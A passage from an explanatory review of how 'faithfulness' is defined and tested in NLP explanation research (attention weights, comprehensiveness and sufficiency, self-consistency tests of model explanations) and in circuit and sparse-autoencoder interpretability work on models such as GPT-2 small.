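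The results of both experiments with alternative weights may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "explanation". Some researchers, including Rudin in their reading, use "explainability" for a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision. On that view, finding a second set of attention weights does not count against the first. Researchers need to ask people whether they find the explanation convincing, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Alternative weights are a greater concern for someone who wants to know how the inputs led to the output. Wiegreffe and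 Pinter thought their own results should concern anyone looking to attention for the one faithful account of a model.

A plausible heat map can also hide what a model does. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give very little attention to "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. A user looking at the attention weights could easily conclude that the model was unbiased.

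Researchers still repeat the warning about attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. The share of attention on the forbidden word was almost the same when models failed (0.011) as when they succeeded (0.012). The paper cautions that attention weights show where a model routes information but don't directly show whether the model uses it.

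### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they separate faithfulness from plausibility. They found that many researchers had invented their own tests of faithfulness, often without a definition that would allow comparison with other tests. They argued that all the tests rested on three assumptions.

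The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. This is how Jacovi and Goldberg interpret the models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy another model's predictions while using different attention weights. The assumption also implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, which is the idea behind fidelity scores for decision trees.

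The two sorting programs are a counterexample to half of this assumption. A method that described both correctly would give different explanations for identical behaviour and fail the test. Lyu and colleagues make the same objection and do not accept the test as a requirement for faithfulness. Fidelity scores are less vulnerable because they rely only on the other half of the assumption, that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions. If the predictions differ, the reasoning must differ somewhere.

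Under the *prediction assumption*, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place the search for alternative attention weights under this assumption because Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of the same decision on the same text. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are better at refuting faithfulness than at proving it, because a proof might require checking every possible input.

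This assumption can fail too. Suppose a spam filter blocks any message containing "lottery" and checks for "claim your prize" only if that word is absent. If a message contains both, the filter blocks it because of "lottery". If "lottery" is deleted, the filter still blocks the message, but because of "claim your prize". The two messages are nearly identical and the decision is the same, but an accurate explanation would have to change.

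The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that each part contributes independently. It implies that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Researchers rely on this assumption when they erase the words a heat map scores highest and expect the decision to change, or erase the words it scores lowest and expect the decision to stay the same. But words often don't contribute independently. The contribution of "good", for example, depends on whether "not" comes before it.

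Jacovi and Goldberg presented these assumptions as the working definitions that other researchers were already using. They did not endorse them, and they left the question of whether they are valid to later work. In a footnote on the linearity assumption, they say that they do not necessarily support it and that recent criticism of it was justified. A paper that cites them for a definition of faithfulness therefore cannot also cite them as having shown that matching outputs, stable explanations or erased words are adequate tests of it.

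### Five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg recommended five rules for testing. One is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, because most papers did not specify which. Otherwise, people who do not know how a model works may mistake evidence that an explanation is convincing for evidence that it is accurate.

Faithfulness tests should also not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. A person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so these judgements measure plausibility. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a review classifier relies mainly on "the" and "a". This looks wrong, but as Lyu and colleagues point out, the model may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data, and a reader can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Parcalabescu and Frank cite the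 rule against human judgements to explain why they did not run a human study.

For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out gold labels, the correct answers that people supply. An explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a model reads "the worst film ever to win an Oscar" and calls the review positive because of the word "Oscar". A human annotator would mark "worst" as the important word, so a test based on that answer would penalise an explanation that correctly identified "Oscar".

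Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tell researchers not to trust claims that a model is inherently interpretable. Their example is attention, which some researchers had called inherently interpretable before papers published in 2019 cast doubt on the claim. They want explanations from such models to pass the same tests as explanations that a separate method produces afterwards.

The remaining rule is that, in systems that help people make decisions, better user performance is not evidence that explanations are faithful. Researchers often evaluate these systems by measuring whether users perform better with explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that this can show whether an explanation is useful. To show why it is not evidence of faithfulness, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the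 sensible-looking explanations and ignore the odd ones, so their decisions would improve even though every explanation would be false about what the model relied on.

These rules mostly cover what to leave out of a test, but Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted to change what researchers could conclude from one. Researchers usually treated faithfulness as all or nothing and then found a counterexample, which is easy because an explanation leaves out some of what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this would keep producing negative results without helping anyone choose a method. They proposed degrees of faithfulness instead, which might vary between models, tasks or regions of the input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not for others. They did not provide a scale or a threshold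 for "enough", and they described formally defining and measuring these degrees as a central challenge for the field.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed two measures for rationales. The benchmark contains seven datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. It uses those annotations to score plausibility and the model's own outputs to score faithfulness.

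Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer j when it reads the text x, and let r be the rationale. The notation x∖r means the text without the rationale. The measures are:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when researchers remove the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when they keep only the rationale, so lower is better.

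Suppose a model reads "The acting is fine but the plot is tedious and I left early" and gives a probability of 0.90 that the review is negative. The proposed rationale is "tedious" and "left early". Without those words, the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.84.

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06

Both results support the rationale. If the rationale were just "tedious", the model might give 0.82 from that word alone, for a sufficiency of 0.08. But it might also give 0.80 from the rest of the sentence, because "left early" is still there, so comprehensiveness would be only 0.10. The word is enough for the prediction, but the sentence also contains other evidence the model can use.

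Either measure can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident without the rationale, the supposed reason for its answer. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text.

Attention, gradients and LIME score words rather than selecting a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows these methods' scores for a single film-review model.

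| Source of word scores | Agreement with human annotators (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the annotators, but removing its top words reduced the model's confidence less than removing LIME's top words did. Ranking the methods by agreement with the annotators would have given the opposite order from comprehensiveness, the kind of confusion that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to prevent.

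DeYoung and colleagues did not apply their faithfulness measures to models that first extract a passage and then classify the text from that passage alone. They regarded these models as inherently faithful because the extracted passage shows exactly which words the classifier received. A footnote adds that this assumes the extractor and the classifier are independent. Otherwise, an extractor could classify a whole review as negative and pass on only a full stop as a signal to the classifier. The classifier would have used only the full stop, but this would not explain why the system classified the review as negative. This possibility is a good reason for the rule against trusting claims of inherent interpretability.

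Deleting words causes the same difficulty as covering parts of a photograph. In the example above, removing the rationale leaves "The acting is fine but the plot is and I", which might lower the model's confidence just because it is strange. Lyu and colleagues warn that researchers can therefore mistake unimportant words for important ones. The problem can make comprehensiveness look too good and sufficiency look too bad, since the rationale alone, "tedious left early", is not a normal review either.

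Comparing a method with random deletion helps, because random deletion also produces strange text. But the problem remains, because some deletions damage a sentence more than others. On a dataset of sentence pairs averaging 16 words, the words with the highest attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words. The attention weights may have picked poor words, or the fragments they left may have been especially confusing to the model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

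A method called ROAR retrains the model on the shortened texts so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use the remaining words in ways the original did not. DeYoung and colleagues kept the original model. They did not claim to have found the best measures, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. The 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* still includes the comprehensiveness test.

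### Doubts about whether the tests measure faithfulness

Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness four years after Jacovi and Goldberg asked for one. Researchers typically chose one test and in effect defined faithfulness as whatever it measured. The results of different tests were often incomparable or contradictory. Their survey keeps the loose definition of faithfulness as accuracy about the reasoning process, and repeats the mistaken Harrington citation for it. It treats most of the formal tests as ways to catch unfaithful explanations rather than to certify faithful ones.

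Some tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Lyu and colleagues point out that an explanation can do this simply by giving the answer away. If the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, the word "not" in the explanation may be a strong clue to the model's answer, whatever its reasoning was. The 2026 test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids the simplest version of this problem because the observer has to predict the model's answer to an altered question.

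Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly to tests of the explanations that language models write about their own answers. In one such test, researchers insert a word into the question. If the model's answer changes and its explanation does not mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure *self-consistency*, whether a model's outputs agree with each other. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. They therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

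They ran eight existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the share of explanations that passed on one dataset ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of this spread arises because the 65% is for explanations written after the answer and the 1% is for reasoning written before it. But the tests of reasoning written before the answer also disagreed, with one at 1% and the other four between 47% and 58%.

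The results for GPT-2, an older and weaker model, show how a test's design can determine the score. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers changed the text. Five of the tests examined reasoning that came before the answer. On the same dataset, GPT-2 scored 100% faithful on the two that count an unchanged answer as faithful, and 0% on the three that require the answer to change when researchers damage the reasoning.

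Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure called CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the model's answer and how much to its explanation. The score is 1 when the two patterns match and falls as they diverge. They consider CC-SHAP a step closer to the model's internals but say that it also measures self-consistency.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, defend the older name. They reply that if changing an input changes the output, the model's reasoning does depend on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. In one example, a model judges the claim "The horses are scrawny" from a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage. It first answers that the claim may or may not be true. After the researchers change "four horses" to "four joyous horses", it answers that the claim is false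 and explains that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. The explanation is a poor argument, but it correctly identifies the word that changed the answer.

This reply works if faithfulness requires only that an explanation name the inputs that affected the answer. It does not show that the explanation describes the steps from those inputs to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase "reasoning process" is compatible with either requirement.

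Siegel and colleagues found a different fault in the word-insertion test. A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole question into its explanation, because the explanation would then always mention the inserted word. Their alternative measures the correlation between how far a word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. For the largest Llama 2 model, explanations on a set of common-sense questions looked better than those on a set of sentence pairs by the original test (24.1% unfaithful against 29.3%), but much worse by the new measure (a correlation of 0.083 against 0.411). This was probably because the common-sense explanations repeated large parts of the question.

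Researchers still called such tests faithfulness tests in 2026, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*. Parcalabescu and Frank had suggested that future work might turn to mechanistic interpretability, since they thought nobody could judge these explanations without looking inside the model. Siegel and colleagues doubt that looking inside is enough. They cite a 2022 method that searched a model's activations for signs that it "knows" an answer is untrue. Later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues think that measuring faithfulness reliably may require combining tests of a model's internals with tests of its outputs.

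## Circuit research: faithfulness as preserved performance

Circuit researchers usually measure faithfulness by how much of a model's performance on a task remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave a formula for this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) credited the term "faithfulness" to them in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

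In 2020, Olah and colleagues had already described circuits as networks of features, which are meaningful directions in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues instead used attention heads as their units and tried to explain how a real language model performs one task from start to finish.

### Finding a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

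They measured performance mainly by the *logit difference*, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

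To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, including where names go, but not which names they are. Setting activations to zero had given noisy results.

They worked backwards from the output to find the circuit, using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what a single head sent to one later part of the model, such as the final output, with what it would have sent on a sentence with unrelated names. All the other heads kept their normal activations, so any change had to come through that head's direct connection. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered.

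Three heads near the end of the model had a large effect of this kind. They attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads Name Mover Heads.

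The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four earlier heads, found by path patching, steer them away from "John". These four are called the S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for "subject"), and they rely on heads that detect a repeated name. Together the heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

The S-Inhibition Heads send two pieces of information about the repeated name: which name it is and where it first appeared. To separate them, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

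2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, while t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". This is evidence about mechanism because it concerns the information one group of heads passes to another.

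The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues tested it without ablating any of the model's MLPs, the layers that process each position in the text separately. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains what the attention heads do but leaves out other parts the model needs.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues wrote that explanations of models can easily mislead, and they proposed three criteria for checking theirs. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. *Faithfulness* requires a small gap between the two:

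|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46. The circuit's logit difference was therefore about 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can meet this criterion and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and it gives the right answer if either of them does. One of them alone would match the model's performance perfectly. *Completeness* deals with this problem by comparing the circuit and the full model after the same components have gone from both. For any set K of components from the circuit,

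|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K ablated as well". In the example, let C be one of the two parallel circuits and let K be all of it. Nothing remains of C, but the full model can still do the task with its other circuit, so the gap is large.

*Minimality* concerns unnecessary components. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

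is large. Without K, this test would wrongly reject useful components that have a backup. If C includes both of the parallel circuits, removing one component makes no difference until the other circuit has gone.

When the researchers ablated all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to their circuit.

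"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which push the output away from the correct name. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1, or 3%, of the model's, while the larger circuit's was within 13%. But ablation easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Ablating a random set of heads, or a whole class, damaged it far more than the full model, where the backup heads could compensate. Someone who compared the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the one that left out more of the mechanism.

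The larger circuit passed these tests of completeness but failed a harder one. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the researchers searched for sets with a large gap by building up K one component at a time. Some of these sets had gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search. On minimality, every head in the larger circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so each has some effect, though some have very little.

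Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. The circuit depends on detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of both names and the clause where John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. The result fits their account of the mechanism. But they noted that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the model processes them.

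### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of it with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Conmy had also worked on the indirect-object study, which is partly how the measure passed from one paper to the next.

ACDC treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each connection, it replaces the activation with one from a corrupted input, a similar text that lacks the information needed for the task. It then removes the connection for good if

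D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full model, H is the circuit so far, and H′ is H without the connection. D is the KL divergence between two sets of next-word probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. On a task that involved completing years, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand.

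Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to the logit difference because a circuit can do a task better than the model it comes from. In an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference, it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, and in other experiments they found circuits with values above 15. A circuit that prefers "Mary" so much more strongly than the model does describes the model inaccurately. The same principle applied to fidelity in rule extraction, where an explanation was supposed to reproduce the model's mistakes.

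"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" uses "faithfulness" for matching the model's performance, but only in an appendix. Elsewhere it says that the connections in the graph have to be "faithful to the model's computation", which is closer to requiring that the circuit and the model share a mechanism. The paper evaluates ACDC, its algorithm for finding circuits, on whether it finds the subgraph that corresponds to the model's underlying algorithm and whether it leaves out components that play no part. It describes its measures of these two properties as imperfect. One measure is overlap with circuits that researchers had found by hand, but those circuits may contain mistakes. The other combines a circuit's KL divergence with its number of connections.

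Two of their test models were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the researchers knew the correct circuits. When ACDC ablated by setting activations to zero, it recovered both circuits perfectly. With corrupted inputs, it scored 0.68 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5. Even in these very simple models, whether ACDC found the right circuit depended on the choice of ablation.

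### The normalised circuit score

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) define a circuit as the smallest subgraph whose behaviour on a task is faithful to the model's. They treat faithfulness as central, writing that "faithfulness is what justifies studying circuits, rather than the full model". They note that earlier papers had used different definitions of "faithful", so they set out their own test precisely.

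In their test, the model reads a normal input, but every connection outside the circuit carries its activation from a corrupted input. Different tasks have different measures of performance, so they normalise the result:

circuit score = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's, and b′ is the full model's performance on corrupted inputs. If the circuit contains no connections, every activation comes from the corrupted input, so b′ is also the performance of the fully ablated model. The fully ablated model therefore scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

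On their version of the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.80 on normal inputs and 0.03 on corrupted ones. Suppose a circuit reaches 3.25:

circuit score = (3.25 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 3.22 / 3.77 ≈ 0.85

That would just meet their target of 85%. They wanted circuits that reached it with only 1–2% of the model's connections.

The score compares a circuit with an ablated model, which may perform very differently from random guessing. In a task of naming a capital's country, the corrupted input contains a different capital, so the ablated model gives the wrong country a much higher logit than the right one. Its logit difference is −6.72, against 6.12 for the full model. A circuit that gave both countries equal logits would score about 0.52.

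Hanna and colleagues used the score to test edge attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, because ablating them all separately is slow. The circuits it found shared many components with circuits that people had found by hand, but this overlap was weaker evidence that the method worked than it looked. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still be useless if it lacks a crucial connection, such as the one from the input to the first MLP. The smallest circuit the method found that included at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for indirect objects had a score of 0%. For a version of the task about years, the equivalent figure was 51%.

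Hanna and colleagues improved edge attribution patching by using integrated gradients, a technique from feature attribution. They observed that edge attribution patching was essentially identical to an older method for scoring input words and had the same fault. If the gradient at the normal input is zero, the estimate is zero even when ablating the connection would change the output. They therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the normal one. The resulting circuits scored at least as well as those found by the original method on all six main tasks, and much better on some.

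They warned that a circuit with a good score may still be incomplete. For a task about naming the category a word belongs to, one version of their method found a circuit that fully matched the model with 2,000 connections. Circuits chosen by ablating each connection scored lower. They suspected that their circuit might have scored so well because it missed important heads that work against the right answer. They wrote that many circuits can have the same score, while a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be "relatively unique". They did not run a completeness test like the one in the indirect-object study because it required a lot of computation and they saw no clear way to choose which components to ablate.

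### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the score to circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Their main task was agreement between subjects and verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to choose "does" over "do" because the subject is "athlete". They define faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

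where m is a measure of performance, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component set to its average. This is the same normalisation with a different kind of ablation. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 features and error terms were enough to preserve most of the performance. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half of it.

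The error terms are the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues included them in the circuits as extra components. When they removed the error terms from the model's residual stream, performance dropped severely. A high faithfulness score for one of these circuits is therefore partly due to components that nobody can interpret.

For completeness, they ablated the circuit and scored the rest of the model. The ideal score is 0, which would mean that no other part of the model can do the task. This is one case of the indirect-object study's completeness test, where K is the whole circuit. It would catch the model with two parallel circuits, but it might miss faults that appear only when some of the circuit's components are absent. Together, the two scores resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures for rationales, with model components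 in place of words.

Marks and colleagues also presented a circuit of 86 components as a case study. They set a high threshold for including components so that they could label all of them. They described the result as an interpretable algorithm with two pathways, one that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, and another that carries this information past the words between the subject and the verb. The circuit's score was 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the performance that ablation removes. The algorithm may correctly describe part of what the model does, but there is no reason to think from this score that it describes most of it.

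In a separate experiment, the researchers used a circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance and down from 87.4%. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly improved a classifier by deleting words that LIME had exposed. Here the researchers changed the model's internal activations, so the result is direct evidence that the classifier had been using the features they removed.

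The word has since become routine in the field. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit research, cites several works with "faithful" or "faithfulness" in their titles, including a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders which argues that measures of faithfulness are not robust. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find circuits by removing connections and uses faithfulness, defined through causal intervention, as its reward. Researchers first used preserved performance to check finished circuits, and now also use it as a goal when searching for them.

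### The case for the circuit score

Circuit researchers have good reasons for using the word as they do. They define it with a formula, so readers can see exactly what they are claiming. Jacovi and Goldberg had wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness but offered no scale. The circuit score provides one for a given model, task, set of inputs and kind of ablation.

The test also changes the inside of the model. LIME treats a classifier as a black box, so it could give the same explanation for two classifiers that work differently. A circuit has to do the task with the model's own components. This requirement rules out many false explanations that would pass a test of the unmodified model's answers. For example, insertion sort could not pass as a circuit in a merge-sort program, because the program doesn't contain that procedure.

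A common score lets researchers compare methods, as Hanna and colleagues did across six tasks, without relying on a hand-made circuit that may be wrong. The score also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, so a circuit that looks absurd can score 0.95 while an elegant one scores 0.21.

Wang and colleagues introduced faithfulness together with completeness and minimality, and did not offer it as sufficient evidence of a mechanism. They gave an example of a faithful circuit that omits half the mechanism, and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. Most of their section on validation contradicts the accusation that they confused preserved performance with a full explanation.

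This last defence is weaker for some of the later work. Hanna and colleagues discussed completeness but did not test it, and Marks and colleagues tested only one case of it. Faithfulness was likely to spread faster as a measure because it takes one extra run of the model on each input, whereas a full test of completeness would need a run for every subset of the circuit.

The circuit score also measures output agreement, even though researchers obtain it by intervening inside the model. It shows that a set of components can produce the model's behaviour under one kind of ablation. The evidence that the Name Mover Heads copy names, or that the S-Inhibition Heads send information about position, came from other experiments.

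### Did circuit researchers borrow the word without its rules?

If they did, one might expect their papers not to cite the earlier literature on faithfulness. The table shows how four of the papers use the word and whether they cite two of the main NLP papers on it.

| Paper | What faithfulness means | Cites Jacovi and Goldberg | Cites DeYoung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A small gap between the logit differences of circuit and model | No | No |
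| Conmy and colleagues | Matching the model's performance, a use they credit to the indirect-object study | Yes | No |
| Hanna and colleagues | Keeping the model's performance on a task when corrupted activations replace the rest | No | No |
| Marks and colleagues | The share of performance that remains when averages replace the rest | No | No |

The first three papers in the table do not cite Ribeiro and colleagues' work on LIME either. On the whole, then, these researchers did not present their measure as a version of the older ones. Most of these papers also do not mention Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines for faithfulness, which gives some support to the claim that circuit researchers adopted the term without the rules for its use.

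But one paper in the table is a clear exception. Conmy and colleagues list Jacovi and Goldberg's paper among their references, so at least one early circuit paper has a direct link to the NLP definition. The citation does not show that they accepted Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, and when they explain the word "faithfulness" they mention only the indirect-object study.

Wang and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's NLP paper, which had asked whether attention weights are faithful explanations, to support their warning that explanations can be misleading. In the next sentence they introduce their three criteria as a remedy. Their paper doesn't give a source for its own use of "faithfulness", so readers can't tell from it whether the word came from NLP. Still, they knew of the dispute that had led NLP researchers to ask for better tests, and they proposed tests of their own.

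Methods also passed between the communities, with credit. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of a technique that Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov co-authored that 2020 study, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and *Sparse Feature Circuits*. He also co-edited the 2021 proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop, in which Michael Hanna published a paper. Marks and colleagues, who include Aaron Mueller, adapted data for their experiments on verbs from a 2021 NLP paper by Mueller, Belinkov and others.

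A missing citation does not show that the researchers were unaware of the NLP work. Two of the papers that do not cite Jacovi and Goldberg have authors who had published in NLP for years. These researchers may have thought the connection too obvious to mention, or regarded their measure as a separate idea with the same name. The word may also have come from work that tests whether a proposed causal model matches a network's internal one. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 paper from that line of work, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* by Geiger, Potts and Icard.

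Researchers can also arrive at a rule independently. Conmy and colleagues ran their search methods on networks with scrambled weights to see whether the methods would find circuits that do not exist, and some did. This test is much like the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for saliency maps, but Conmy and colleagues do not cite their paper. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers how interpretable their features were and reported the ratings separately from the faithfulness score, as Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines would require.

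Four papers are too few to describe a whole field, and they share several authors. They are still evidence against the idea that newcomers took the word from NLP without knowing what it meant there. Most of them can still be faulted for not saying how their sense of "faithfulness" relates to the older one. Readers who know only the NLP definition have to work out for themselves that a high score refers to performance under ablation.

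## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: from reconstruction to mechanistic faithfulness

Marks and colleagues had to include error terms in the circuits they built from sparse autoencoder features, because an autoencoder does not reconstruct a model's activations exactly. Researchers who use autoencoders or transcoders therefore measure how much their approximation loses, and many call this measurement fidelity or faithfulness.

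### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, into a longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The W and b terms are learned numbers, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative values with zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the hypothetical example of the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me". The active features there might represent personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. Training minimises

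‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second part adds up the feature values, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. With a higher λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features for each activation but rebuilds it less accurately.

Researchers often convert the reconstruction error into explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always giving the average activation. But a small error of one kind may affect a language model's output more than a large error of another. Researchers therefore also put the rebuilt activations back into the model, run the later layers on them, and measure how much worse the model predicts text, using the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability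 that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both scores to measure "reconstruction fidelity" and notes that explained variance doesn't measure how errors affect the model's performance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the change in loss for nine language models. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.96 to 4.04, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct next token fell by about 8%. For the largest Pythia model in the comparison, the loss rose by 0.24, and the same mean fell by about 21%.

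Many papers normalise the change. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives the usual formula for "loss recovered", which it treats as a measure of fidelity:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Hanna and colleagues' circuit score uses the same normalisation and has the same weakness, which is that a worse baseline raises the score. If zeroing the activations raised GPT-2's loss to 6.0, the autoencoder above would score 0.96, but if it raised the loss to 10.0, the same autoencoder would score 0.99.

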